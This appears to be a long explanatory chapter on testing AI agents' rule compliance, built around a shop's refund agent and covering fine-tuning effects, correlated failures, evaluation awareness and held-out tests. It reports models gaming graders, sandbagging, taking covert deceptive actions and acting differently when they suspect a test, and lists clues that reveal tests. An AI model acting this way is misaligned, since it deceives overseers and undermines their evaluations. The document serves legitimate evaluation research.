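The task involved no safety rules, so the study can't show how often a compliance prompt would fail this way. But a test result is evidence about a particular combination of model, prompt and harness, as Claude Opus 5's different leak rates in two harnesses showed. Once the shop replaces its model, its 50 passes are evidence about the old agent.

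### Training after the tests

Two studies seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether safety survives further training. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained five models to browse the web or write code, using only harmless examples. In all eight comparisons, the models carried out more harmful requests after training than before. Llama-3.1-8B went from completing 23.8 per cent of harmful web tasks to 61.9 per cent, while its success on harmless web tasks rose from 2.4 to 22.4 per cent.

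Part of that rise must come from greater skill, because a model that can barely use a browser can't do much harm with one. Two of the three web models refused slightly more often after training. But skill can't explain all of the rise, because in the coding setting Llama's score on harmless tasks stayed at 71.8 per cent while the share of harmful tasks it completed rose from 43.4 to 66.1 per cent and its refusals fell from 15.2 to 2.6 per cent.

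Most of the test requests in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) were legitimate but easy to handle carelessly. In one, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't say to what. Qwen2.5-7B chose 1,500 mg without asking. After a round of safety training, it asked for the dose.

Plaut then trained the safer models to be more helpful and measured how much of the improvement was left:

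$$\text{persistence}=\frac{S_{\text{both}}-S_{\text{help}}}{S_{\text{safe}}-S_{\text{help}}}$$

Here $S_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety score after safety training alone, $S_{\text{help}}$ the score after helpfulness training alone, and $S_{\text{both}}$ the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. With invented scores of 2.50, 1.50 and 2.34, persistence is 0.84 ÷ 1.00, or 84 per cent, which matches the average Plaut found. Plaut's individual results ranged from 64 per cent to slightly over 100 per cent.

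| | Hahm and colleagues | Plaut |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour | carrying out a harmful request | handling a legitimate request recklessly |
| Source of the safety | the developers' original training | new training on the same benchmark |
| Later training | examples of agents completing tasks | pairs of runs, the more helpful one preferred |
| Safety afterwards | lower in all eight comparisons | 84 per cent of the gain remained |

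Several of these differences could explain the results. Refusing conflicts directly with completing a task, so training on examples in which the agent always acts will weaken refusals. Hahm and colleagues found that nearly all of Llama's refusals began with "I cannot" or "I can't", and that training had shifted the opening words towards carrying out the task, as one would expect if refusals depend on only the first few words of a response. Asking for a missing dose conflicts much less with being helpful, and Plaut's scoring typically gave two of the three helpfulness points to an agent that offered clear options without acting. A model could therefore learn to be more helpful without learning to ask less.

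The age and origin of the safety training also matter. Plaut's models had just learned caution from the same kind of simulated tool work that the helpfulness training used, whereas the refusals that Hahm and colleagues tested came mostly from chat training and had to carry over to tool use. Plaut's models had also started out unsafe on this benchmark, despite their developers' training, so they had little original safety to lose.

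A less reassuring explanation, which Plaut has not ruled out, is that the helpfulness training was weak. When Plaut reversed the order, only 4 to 11 per cent of the earlier gains in helpfulness persisted on average after safety training. This would be expected if the safety training was much stronger. A cleaner test would train Plaut's safety-trained models on the web-browsing examples from Hahm and colleagues, then measure both their refusals of harmful requests and their care with legitimate ones.

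Some other evidence suggests that further training erodes safety. Shao and colleagues found lower safety in every model they tested that had trained on self-generated tasks, even when the tasks contained nothing harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's safe rate only from 59.5 to 62.8 per cent. The shop should therefore test the agent on both impostors and vague requests after any further training, including an update by its supplier, because its treatment of either may have changed.

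### From untested conditions to severe harm

A shop that loses some refunds can recover. Some people think the same weakness could contribute to a catastrophe when agents control more important systems. The argument has four premises:

1. Agents can do most harm when they run for a long time, with wide permissions and in many copies.
2. Developers test those settings least.
3. Copies of an agent share the same faults.
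4. Developers rely on test results when they decide what to release.

A developer could therefore release an agent with a dangerous fault because it tested well, and the fault could then appear in many places at once.

Agents can plausibly do more harm than earlier systems. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists the features that set agents apart, including that their errors compound over many steps, their tools give them access to outside systems, and human checks are far apart. These are reasons to expect greater harm, not measurements of it. Of the three, permission to act on outside systems probably matters most, since an agent that can only draft replies can run for a month without doing much damage.

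There is good evidence for the second premise, and cost is much of the reason it holds. Salle and colleagues study long runs, but they could afford only three of the 20 papers in one benchmark and two tasks from another. Most safety benchmarks place the threat at the start of a session, and OpenAI's evaluations missed what its long-running model did. Developers can close this gap by paying for longer tests, as OpenAI has begun to do. The gap in permissions is harder to close, because nobody can test an agent freely on a real power grid, and a simulation may differ from the real grid in ways that the model can detect.

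The third premise concerns how failures cluster. Suppose 10,000 copies of an agent all meet an unusual situation on the same day, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing. About 100 will fail, almost certainly between 70 and 130. Now suppose instead that the model has a 1 per cent chance of having a fault that makes every copy fail in that situation. The average is still 100 failures, but either no copies fail or all 10,000 do. Staff who can deal with 100 failures may be unable to deal with 10,000.

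Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. In Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment, copies of one model responded differently to the same flaw in a checker. But the trick for exploiting the flaw had spread through their shared library, so copies that behave differently at first can still fail together if they share notes or memory.

The fourth premise is only partly true. Developers do use test results, and the shop in this example uses little else. But OpenAI did not expect its evaluations to be complete, so it restricted access to its long-running model and monitored its use. The replies to the argument build on this approach, on the assumption that tests will miss something.

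If three layered safeguards each miss 10 per cent of violations, and their misses are independent, together they miss one in a thousand. The weak point is the assumption of independence. If 5 per cent of violations are of a kind that every layer misses, the combined miss rate can't fall below 5 per cent. A monitor built on the same model as the agent, or one that reads the same faulty summary, is likely to miss the same problems the agent does. Limits in ordinary code are less prone to this. If the payment system blocks payouts above a total of £2,000 a day across all copies of the shop's agent, it caps the loss even from faults nobody anticipated.

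A limited release gives a new agent to a few users first. If the shop sees no serious violation in 1,000 independent real conversations, it can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.3 per cent. At 10,000 conversations a day, that could still mean up to 30 serious violations daily, so a small trial catches common faults but can miss rare ones. It also can't reveal faults that depend on scale or on conditions that arise after the trial ends, such as the shop's Christmas rush.

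Pausing an agent limits harm if somebody notices the problem in time and the agent's actions are reversible. OpenAI could pause its model, but the other contestants had already read the public post, and closing it could not undo that. The damage in that case was trivial, but a disclosed medical record is just as hard to take back, and a transfer of money may be too.

The replies are strong where harm builds up slowly and people can undo it, which covers most of what the shop's agent does, but weaker where a single action is irreversible or many copies act within minutes. The argument does not show that a catastrophe is likely, since it includes no estimate of how often a hidden fault would be severe or how often every layer would miss it. But it is a reason for developers to widen an agent's permissions more slowly than its test scores improve, and to require human approval for irreversible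 actions.

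## Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. An agent that can tell a test from a real conversation may behave differently in use, even if nobody changes the agent, its tools or the mix of customers. In the notation for distribution shift, its violation rates on the same kind of case in testing and in use, $f(x)$ and $g(x)$, can then differ.

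The usual worry is that an agent keeps the rules only while it thinks someone is checking, and so looks safer in tests than it is. There is evidence for this, but OpenAI has also found models that break rules more often in tests than in real use.

### What reveals a test

OpenAI names three kinds of clue that a model is being tested: tool replies that don't fit together, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. One of the shop's test records might show a parcel arriving the day before the customer ordered it. All 50 test customers might live in the same street. A test impostor might fail the identity check and demand his wife's new address in a single message, which a real impostor probably wouldn't do. More capable models detect more of these clues, so a new generation can recognise a test that the previous one didn't. Even deployment simulation,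 which replays real conversations, can be recognised as a test if a simulated tool reply contradicts something earlier in the chat.

The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 experiment by Needham and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools, and two human reviewers scored 0.996. The best models scored only 0.71 to 0.77 on ordinary chats. Some models recognised a benchmark's formatting or its made-up web pages, and a few named the benchmark. The models also answered "test" too often, so an agent may sometimes treat a real customer as part of a test.

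These scores measure how well a model can recognise a test when asked. The question itself is a clue, and a model that could answer it correctly may work through a task without ever considering whether it is a test.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a study of open-weight models, found that awareness of being tested depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario looked. A more realistic scenario may therefore not be the best way to hide a test. If the finding holds for the shop, its engineers should worry less about whether the test customers' addresses look real and more about whether a real customer would make the request.

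### How optimisation can teach a model to look for tests

A model can learn to detect tests even if nobody intends it to. Suppose the shop trains its agent on 50 rule tests, which score only whether it kept the rules, and on 500 sales chats, which score only whether it solved the customer's problem. An agent that always checks identity gets full marks on the rule tests but solves only 80 per cent of the sales chats, because some customers lose patience. An agent that checks identity only when the conversation looks like a rule test also gets full marks, and it solves 86 per cent of the sales chats. Training will favour the second agent as long as the model can tell the two sets apart.

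OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that a related behaviour, metagaming, developed during training. It defines metagaming as reasoning about grading, reward or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model is in. This is broader than evaluation awareness. The shop's agent is metagaming if it keeps to the refund limit because a monitor might catch it, whether or not it believes it is in a test.

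Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied OpenAI's o3 model during the reinforcement learning that built its skills, before any safety training. On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of runs in which o3 wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the training contained no alignment tests. It never wrote this on tests of engineering skill, but broader metagaming rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning does not fully explain the increase, because in one scenario metagaming rose while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same. The model also began to search its environment for a grader that it assumed was there.

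This made o3 no safer. Its rate of misaligned actions moved up and down during the training and ended about where it began.

In a scenario that tempts a model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9 per cent of runs late in that training to 2.7 per cent in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the later training made the model honest or taught it to keep its thoughts about graders out of its written reasoning. In another scenario, where a high score on a quiz would block the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent.

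They also point out a risk in the otherwise sensible practice of turning misbehaviour caught in real use into new tests and then optimising against them. The misbehaviour that survives will be the kind that occurs when the model correctly believes that nobody will catch it.

Commercial models are saying more often that they think they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, first saw this happen spontaneously in Claude Sonnet 3.7, in 1 or 2 per cent of runs, according to its talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of this awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

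### Noticing, guessing and acting differently

For example, one of the shop's test records might contain the note "Fraud review: do not change this address". The agent notices that the data look fake, guesses that the tester wants to know whether it obeys stray instructions in a customer's file, and changes the address to show that it doesn't. It could instead have noticed nothing, guessed correctly that the test was checking whether it heeds warnings, or behaved as usual despite its guess.

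Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a test in which the right response is to ignore dangerous instructions. A model may realise it is in an alignment test and still conclude that the tester rewards following every instruction.

A model's behaviour in a test can depend heavily on what it thinks is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the reasoning of Qwen3-32B on a set of safety prompts. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. Some developers alter a model's activations before a safety test to suppress test awareness in general. Given these results, this may remove two opposing influences at once, with an unpredictable effect on the score.

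Behaviour can also change without any sign in the reasoning. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* reports the effect of telling models in the system prompt that safety researchers would review the response. Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests, and a large Qwen3 model became 22 points more likely to refuse them. Neither model mentioned the evaluation. The words "safety researchers" may have affected the answers directly, without the models forming any belief about a test. Either way, a developer who relied on counting mentions of testing would not have detected the effect.

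A little algebra shows how these pieces combine. Let $s$ be the share of test conversations in which the shop's agent suspects a test, and $s'$ the share of real ones in which it does. Let $v_a$ be its violation rate when it suspects a test and $v_u$ its rate when it doesn't. If the cases are otherwise alike,

$$\text{rate in use} - \text{rate in tests} = (s-s')(v_u-v_a)$$

Suppose $s=0.7$, $s'=0.1$ and $v_u=10$ per cent, all invented values. An agent that always guesses the aim correctly and becomes careful might have $v_a=2$ per cent. Its violation rate is then 4.4 per cent in tests and 9.2 per cent in use. If instead half its guesses are the opposite of the real aim, and it breaks the rule in 38 per cent of those conversations, $v_a$ rises to 20 per cent. The violation rate is then 17 per cent in tests and 11 per cent in use, although the agent is just as good at spotting tests.

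### Better behaviour in tests

*Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, states the common expectation that a model may change its behaviour to appear less dangerous if it recognises a test. The best-known evidence comes from an attempt to train models against scheming, which means pretending to share the developer's aims while secretly pursuing others.

*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, to read a short text of principles and reason about it before acting. The first principle bans covert actions and strategic deception. They measured how often the models took covert actions, meaning that they deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to the task, in 26 evaluations that other researchers had built separately from the training tasks. The rate fell from 13 to 0.4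 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

The improvement carried over to unfamiliar tests, which is a striking success for optimisation against a written rule. But OpenAI warned that the models' awareness of being tested might confound this result. The models recognised tests more often after the training, and this awareness affected their behaviour. A model schemed more when the researchers removed thoughts about evaluation from its reasoning, and less when they inserted such thoughts.

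Stated awareness of being tested can explain at most roughly a sixth of o3's improvement. It rose from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent of runs. Even if every one of those extra runs would otherwise have contained a covert action, they would account for only 2.2 points of the 12.6-point fall in covert actions. Most of the improvement must therefore have another cause, which could be better behaviour or awareness that o3 never wrote down.

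In a further test, on conversations representative of ChatGPT's real traffic, the same training cut deception by only about half, from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent, rather than by a factor of thirty. OpenAI measured the two reductions differently and doesn't fully understand why they differ, but models may well suspect a test less often in ordinary conversations.

Editing a model's reasoning doesn't always have this effect. Jonnalagadda (2026) cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which adding or removing sentences about evaluation did little to change the behaviour of open-weight reasoning models.

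Newer models may respond more strongly to signs of a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran two Claude models in an environment that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut, with and without a line at the top of the prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57 per cent of runs without the line and 53 per cent with it, while Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of peralice's other trap environments, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task that had a weak grader. peralice ran these checks in a couple of days and calls them very tentative, and the comparison with and without the line covers only one environment. They are still a reason not to assume that Fable 5.2's 4.1 per cent cheating rate in Gray Swan's scenarios would hold in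 real work.

### Worse behaviour in tests

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, directly compared tests with real use. They measured how six models did on a safety test of whether agents respect warnings, then looked for comparable decisions in anonymised records of real work in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the detailed figures.

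All six models had lower success rates in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They wrote that someone was evaluating them in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent in real use. The real-use rates are much higher than Schoen and Nitishinskaya's estimate that about 0.01 per cent of internal Codex conversations contain metagaming. However, the two studies counted different things, and a conversation in which a warning has just appeared is more likely to look like a test than the average one.

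What the models thought the test was for made a large difference:

| What the model inferred | Success in the test |
|---|---|
| The real aim, respecting warnings | 61.3% |
| The opposite aim, resisting prompt injection | 22.8% |
| All attempts | 46.1% |

In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a file, and a good agent ignores them. A genuine warning can reach the agent in the same way. An agent could take the shop's fraud note for either one, depending on what it expected, so an agent trying to pass a prompt-injection test would ignore the note.

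The figures in the table don't prove that a wrong guess causes the failure. Some warnings may look more like planted instructions than others, which would lead a model both to guess wrongly and to ignore the warning. Hsu and Arnesen tested this by varying what they told the model. Telling it only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct aim or an incorrect one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions, so a belief about the aim can change behaviour. The lack of a significant effect from mentioning only the evaluation needn't conflict with peralice's result, because peralice added a line stating what the benchmark measured.

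The intervention is less informative about the size of the effect. Telling an agent that a test measures respect for warnings is almost telling it to respect warnings, and probably influences it more than its own guess would. It is therefore unclear how much of the 10 to 37 points comes from mistaken guesses.

Something other than awareness may explain some of the gap. Hsu and Arnesen caution that their matching of test cases to real ones is approximate and that six models are too few for firm conclusions. If the warnings in the test were harder to interpret than those in Codex, the models would have done worse even if they had suspected nothing. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* treats such distribution shift as a separate problem and notes that it can remain after a developer has removed every clue. However, the gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong aim, as one would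 expect if their guesses mattered.

OpenAI notes that models with better scores on the test also tended to do better in real use, so it could still help to rank them. Its absolute figures would mislead a developer, however. If the shop trained its agent to do better on a test like this one, it would be correcting a fault partly caused by the test, and might end up with an agent that stops work at every harmless notice in a customer's file.

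A model can behave worse when it can see that it is being graded. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Claude model trained on faulty graders refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but would do such things when the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. Tests that display their scoring would have made this model look much worse than it was in ordinary conversation.

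### Measuring the direction of the bias

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) deals mainly with the danger that tests make models look safer than they are. It argues, based partly on its alignment assessment, that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely, but it lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had already raised this concern in its review of an earlier Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement with that report was over the risk that evaluation awareness had weakened the assessment, and it noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

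Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic also considers sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A model might do this to make its release more likely, or because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly when a test calls for dishonesty. Anthropic is building more realistic tests from real internal transcripts, but admits that its ways of measuring awareness are imperfect. It therefore also monitors models in use, which doesn't depend on fooling them. But Anthropic thinks models may understand this monitoring better than researchers believe.

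Hsu and Arnesen's results are compatible with Anthropic's concern. Their models failed a test of warnings because they often misread it, and the misreading could disappear as models get better at guessing what testers want. Tests of the same rule would then start to overstate the agent's compliance. The shop can't assume that a test overstates or understates compliance, or apply one model's correction to another, because the gap in a single study ranged from about 10 points to 37.

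A developer can measure how far violation rates in tests differ from those in real use by having the same people judge test conversations and real ones of the same kind. This requires large samples. If the true violation rates are 17 per cent in tests and 11 per cent in use, judging 200 test conversations and 200 real ones leaves a margin of error of about 7 points on the difference, which is more than the difference itself. With 1,000 of each, the margin is about 3 points.

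## Held-out evaluation

A held-out test is one whose results the optimiser never sees. The shop could set aside some of its test conversations, tune the prompt on the rest and run the reserved conversations once at the end. If the agent passes every visible test but breaks a rule in 3 per cent of a large reserved set, that 3-point difference estimates $a-v$, the part of the gap that comes from overfitting. The comparison can't detect superficial compliance or distribution shift, because both sets share the same graders and conditions.

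### Hidden tests in TDAD

Rehan's TDAD, in which one coding agent writes tests and another edits the prompt, uses held-out tests as follows:

1. A person writes a specification. It lists the agent's tools, its policies in order of priority and a decision tree for the situations it will meet, with examples to settle vague words such as "ambiguous".
2. A coding agent turns the specification into tests, and may write a test only if it can cite the clause behind it. Each branch of the decision tree gets a basic test, reworded versions of that test, and pairs of cases that differ in one condition. The tools return fixed replies with planted markers, such as an invented social security number, that reveal a leak.
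3. The basic tests become visible. The reworded versions, the pairs and boundary cases, such as an order exactly at the refund limit, stay hidden. Between 30 and 60 per cent of the tests are hidden.
4. Another coding agent runs the visible tests, groups the failures by cause and makes the smallest edit that should fix the largest group. It repeats this for up to six rounds. It can also rewrite the tools' descriptions, for instance to say that the identity check must come before any change to an account.
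5. When the prompt passes every visible test, the hidden tests run in a separate environment.

The agent that edits the prompt works in a container, a sealed software environment with no copy of the hidden tests. The agent can read the visible tests but not change them, because otherwise it could pass a test by rewriting it. Rehan also advises against running all the roles in one continuous session, because a model that had just written the hidden tests would still have them in its context.

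Rehan ran this process three times on each of four specifications. He then made two or three changes to each specification, such as adding a tool or making a policy stricter, and ran the process three more times, starting from the old prompt. The hidden pass rates below include only the runs whose prompt passed every visible test.

| Agent | Successful runs, first version | Successful runs, revised | Hidden pass rate, first version | Hidden pass rate, revised |
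|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 97.6% | 62.5% |
| Data analysis | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 96.6% | 88.3% |
| Incident response | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 95.2% | 80.3% |
| Expense approval | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 99.2% | 81.8% |
| All | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 97.3% | 77.7% |

With the first versions of the rules, almost all of the compliance carried over to the hidden tests. With the revised versions, prompts with a perfect visible score failed more than a fifth of the hidden tests, and the support agent, which is closest to the shop's, did worst. The new prompts had trouble with the new requirements but still passed 97.2 per cent of reserved tests for rules that had not changed. Based on these results, a shop that revised its rules would get a prompt that passes the visible tests about six times in ten, and even that prompt would need more work.

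Some hidden-test failures may come from faulty tests. Two of the five failed revisions ended because the test-writing agent had written tests that contradicted each other, and it could have made similar mistakes in the hidden set. The *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes a case in which three agents correctly located a fault in the same section of an electrical network, but the checker marked them all wrong. The benchmark's reference solution shared code with the checker, so the two agreed despite the error. Its developers now treat a failure by every agent as a probable fault in the test and inspect it. The shop could do the same if every version of the prompt fails its hidden tests.

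Rehan's hidden tests also differ somewhat from the visible ones, because the basic tests are all visible and most of the awkward cases are hidden. The 22-point gap therefore reflects both overfitting and the somewhat greater difficulty of the hidden tests.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played every role, so it can repeat the same misreading in each one. If the model takes "above £100" to include £100, it will write that into the visible tests, the hidden tests and the prompt, and the hidden pass rate will be perfect, just as it would be if the model had understood the rule. Rehan also never removed one safeguard at a time, so the results can't show how much the hidden tests, the isolation or the next safeguard contributes. The model also avoided writing abusive messages, so a person still has to write the messages from angry customers.

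### Deliberately broken prompts

TDAD checks its own tests by mutation testing, which plants faults on purpose and counts how many the tests catch. A third coding agent, which never sees the tests, receives the finished prompt and a list of faults, such as skipping the identity check or revealing personal data to anyone who asks directly. It rewrites the prompt to include one fault. A short probe then confirms that the agent really misbehaves. If five attempts produce no misbehaviour, Rehan drops the fault, which happened with 13 per cent of them. The visible tests then run on each broken prompt that remains:

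$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{broken prompts that fail at least one visible test}}{\text{broken prompts that misbehave}}$$

The average scores ranged from 86 to 100 per cent. In both successful runs on the first version, the tests missed a fault that let the incident-response agent skip looking up the official procedure. A developer who looked only at the perfect visible score would have had no sign that the tests did not check this rule. Tests can miss a fault because no scenario covers it, which leads to overfitting, or because a grader fails to detect it, which allows superficial compliance. The score does not measure how large either problem is.

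A high score can also be partly luck, because one failed test counts as a catch and agents vary from run to run. Suppose a suite has 47 tests, as the support agent's typically did, and a sound agent fails each of them 1 per cent of the time by chance. A faultless prompt would then fail at least one test in 38 per cent of runs ($1-0.99^{47}$). Running the unbroken prompt, and some harmless rewordings of it, through the same tests would show how often this happens. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) has a similar safeguard for ordinary software, where a test suite must reject programs that break the specification and pass any program that follows it. It found that coding agents struggle to write strong test suites from specifications, which is a reason to make the same check in TDAD.

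### How held-out tests wear out

For agents in production, Rehan recommends moving failed hidden tests into the visible set and running the loop again. This helps the agent but inflates its next hidden score. If the shop's agent fails 10 of 45 hidden tests, the 35 that remain hidden are the ones it has just passed, so its next score will start near 100 per cent regardless of how it would do on fresh cases. The shop therefore needs new hidden tests each time. TDAD makes that affordable, since a complete run, with new tests, usually costs two or three dollars.

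Hidden tests also become less reliable with repeated use, even if nobody moves or reads them. Suppose the shop runs its hidden set on every new prompt and releases the prompt only if it scores higher than the last one. The engineer learns only yes or no, but the shop is now using the hidden tests to choose prompts, so the feedback bound for visible tests applies to them too.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses the end of a search, when a developer has a shortlist of prompts and wants a reliable score to report. Its method, SIREN, freezes the shortlist and splits a separate pool of tests in two. It weights the prompts by their results on one part, scores them on the other, then repeats this with new splits and averages the results. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, this sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt beat the default. But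 the weights in the main experiments differ so little that prompts scoring 0.9 and 0.8 get weights of 0.52 and 0.48. The reported score therefore describes a mixture of the shortlisted prompts, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it can differ from the score of the single prompt the developer would deploy.

### Returning only the decision

A developer who can't create new tests for every decision can limit how much each decision reveals about the held-out tests. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called REUSE that does this. In each round, an optimiser uses separate development data to propose $K$ new versions of an agent. REUSE compares each one with the current agent on a fixed held-out set and reports to the optimiser only which version it has accepted, if any.

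The comparison ignores tests on which both agents pass or both fail. If the new version is no better than the old one, it should win at most half of the remaining tests on average. Suppose the two differ on 12 tests and the new version wins 10. The chance of doing at least that well by luck is 79 in 4,096, or 1.9 per cent. That would meet the usual 5 per cent standard for a single comparison, but REUSE requires stronger evidence because the search may make hundreds of comparisons, each shaped by the results of earlier ones.

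To cover them all, REUSE divides a total allowance for error, $\alpha$, over every history that could occur. By round $t$, if the system has accepted $p$ changes, those changes could have come in $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ different ways, and each way leads to $K$ new comparisons. Each comparison gets the allowance

$$\delta = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}$$

These shares add up to no more than $\alpha$. As with the feedback bound, the optimiser's skill makes no difference, because the allowance covers every sequence of decisions it could receive. With $\alpha$ at 5 per cent, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that every accepted change is a real improvement on new cases of the same kind.

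Sun, Zeng and colleagues tested this on a classification task with tabular data. In each search, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds. The researchers ran 30 searches with each method and measured real improvement on 50,000 further examples that no method saw. These are the results with 2,000 held-out tests, and the totals are approximate because the study reports averages per search.

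| Rule for accepting a change | False acceptances | Final real improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Evolving population, best scores kept | 89 of about 429 | 6.72 points |
| Best of eight, if it beats the current version | 75 of about 390 | 7.04 points |
| Ordinary 5 per cent test each time | 4 of about 192 | 6.45 points |
| Allowance split equally over all comparisons | 0 of about 39 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 0 of about 96 | 7.02 points |

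With REUSE, the share of false acceptances fell from as much as 20.7 per cent to zero. The equal split also avoided false acceptances, but it held every comparison to the same strict standard and accepted few changes. REUSE is more lenient at the start, when its allowance per comparison is 50 times larger, and the big improvements are probably available then. The differences narrowed with 10,000 tests. The ordinary test made only three false acceptances and finished slightly ahead of REUSE, at 7.23 points against 7.19.

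False acceptances did little harm in this experiment, since the best-of-eight rule made 75 of them and still improved as much as REUSE. They could matter more for a safety rule, where each one may be a prompt that lets more impostors through, but REUSE would be hard to use there. Suppose the shop's agent fails 6 of 50 held-out tests and an engineer writes a flawless replacement prompt. The new prompt wins all six tests on which the two differ, which would happen by luck 1.6 per cent of the time ($2^{-6}$). In round one, with a single candidate, REUSE requires that probability to be at most 1.25 per cent, so it would reject the flawless prompt. By round ten, after two accepted changes, the limit is about one in a million, and the old agent would have to fail at least 20 tests for a flawless prompt to be accepted. If the old agent breaks the rule in 3 per cent of cases, that would take about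 670 tests.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues leave safety measures to future work. Their guarantee applies to the same graders and the same kind of case, so it protects only against overfitting. Hiding the detailed scores does not necessarily slow the search, since the research agents in Bertran and colleagues' study did as well with yes-or-no feedback as with full scores.

### Choosing what to hold back

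After finding that optimised programs recognise their test settings, Gallego concluded that a held-out variation should be undisclosed and that nobody should be able to list its likely values in advance. Secrecy alone is too weak because models can anticipate common values. In one task, a model wrote special code, unprompted, for a standard size of digital fingerprint because the size is public knowledge. In two other tasks, the held-out grid sizes of 192 and 1,536 exposed specialised programs because the models had prepared for powers of two.

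A refund of £100.01 is an equally obvious choice of test case for the shop. An optimiser could also guess most of the documents that customers offer as proof of identity. Guessing them does no harm if the agent handles every item on the list properly, and Gallego does not count such cases as gaming. It is harmful when the optimiser perfects the listed cases and neglects the rest. The orders in which a customer might reveal facts are much harder to list, as are the ways one message can combine a complaint, a refund and a change of address. If such cases also differ in kind from the visible tests, the result will reflect some distribution shift as well as overfitting.

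Gallego also advises measuring everything the optimiser was supposed to improve. Eight of the nine programs that neglected the untested settings still gave correct answers there, so they would have passed a check on correctness alone. The shop's hidden tests should likewise count both violations and needless refusals.

The rules should stay public. *Relic* (2026) distinguishes between hiding test cases and hiding requirements. If a specification asks a program to handle all valid files of one type, an unseen file of that type is a fair test, but testing it on another type adds a requirement. This distinction makes superficial compliance harder to test. If a shop limits the size of each refund, a hidden test that fails an agent for splitting a refund adds an unwritten requirement. The shop should first apply the limit to each customer's total, then hide examples of the new rule. If people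 who understand the rule's purpose also grade those examples, the hidden tests can measure $b-a$.

Other designs make secrecy easier to keep or to check. The *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* publishes the program that generates its held-out cases but keeps the random seed private, so anyone can inspect the method without seeing the cases. Once somebody discloses the seed, the operator needs a new one. Most of the benchmark's 41 task families produced eight different cases in eight draws. One produced only four because it chose fault locations from a short list, so its cases are easy to enumerate. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes publishing a fingerprint of the encrypted tests so that others can later confirm that nobody altered them. It warns that this does not stop a team from trying many versions privately and submitting the best.

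In a simulation of 13 benchmarks in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), keeping tests private narrowed the gap between score and real quality more on some benchmarks than on others. The effect came from differences in how public and private tests weighted the same abilities. The simulation does not show which real benchmarks have such differences.

### The limit on rare failures

Even a perfect held-out set may be too small to reveal a rare violation. For $n$ independent trials, setting the chance of a clean result, $(1-p)^n$, to 5 per cent gives the highest violation rate $p$ that such a result leaves plausible:

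$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Rehan recommends 50 reruns with no failures allowed for high-risk tests, such as those on personal data and authorisation, though the TDAD experiments did not include these reruns.

| Clean trials | Highest rate still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence | Violations per million actions at that rate |
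|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
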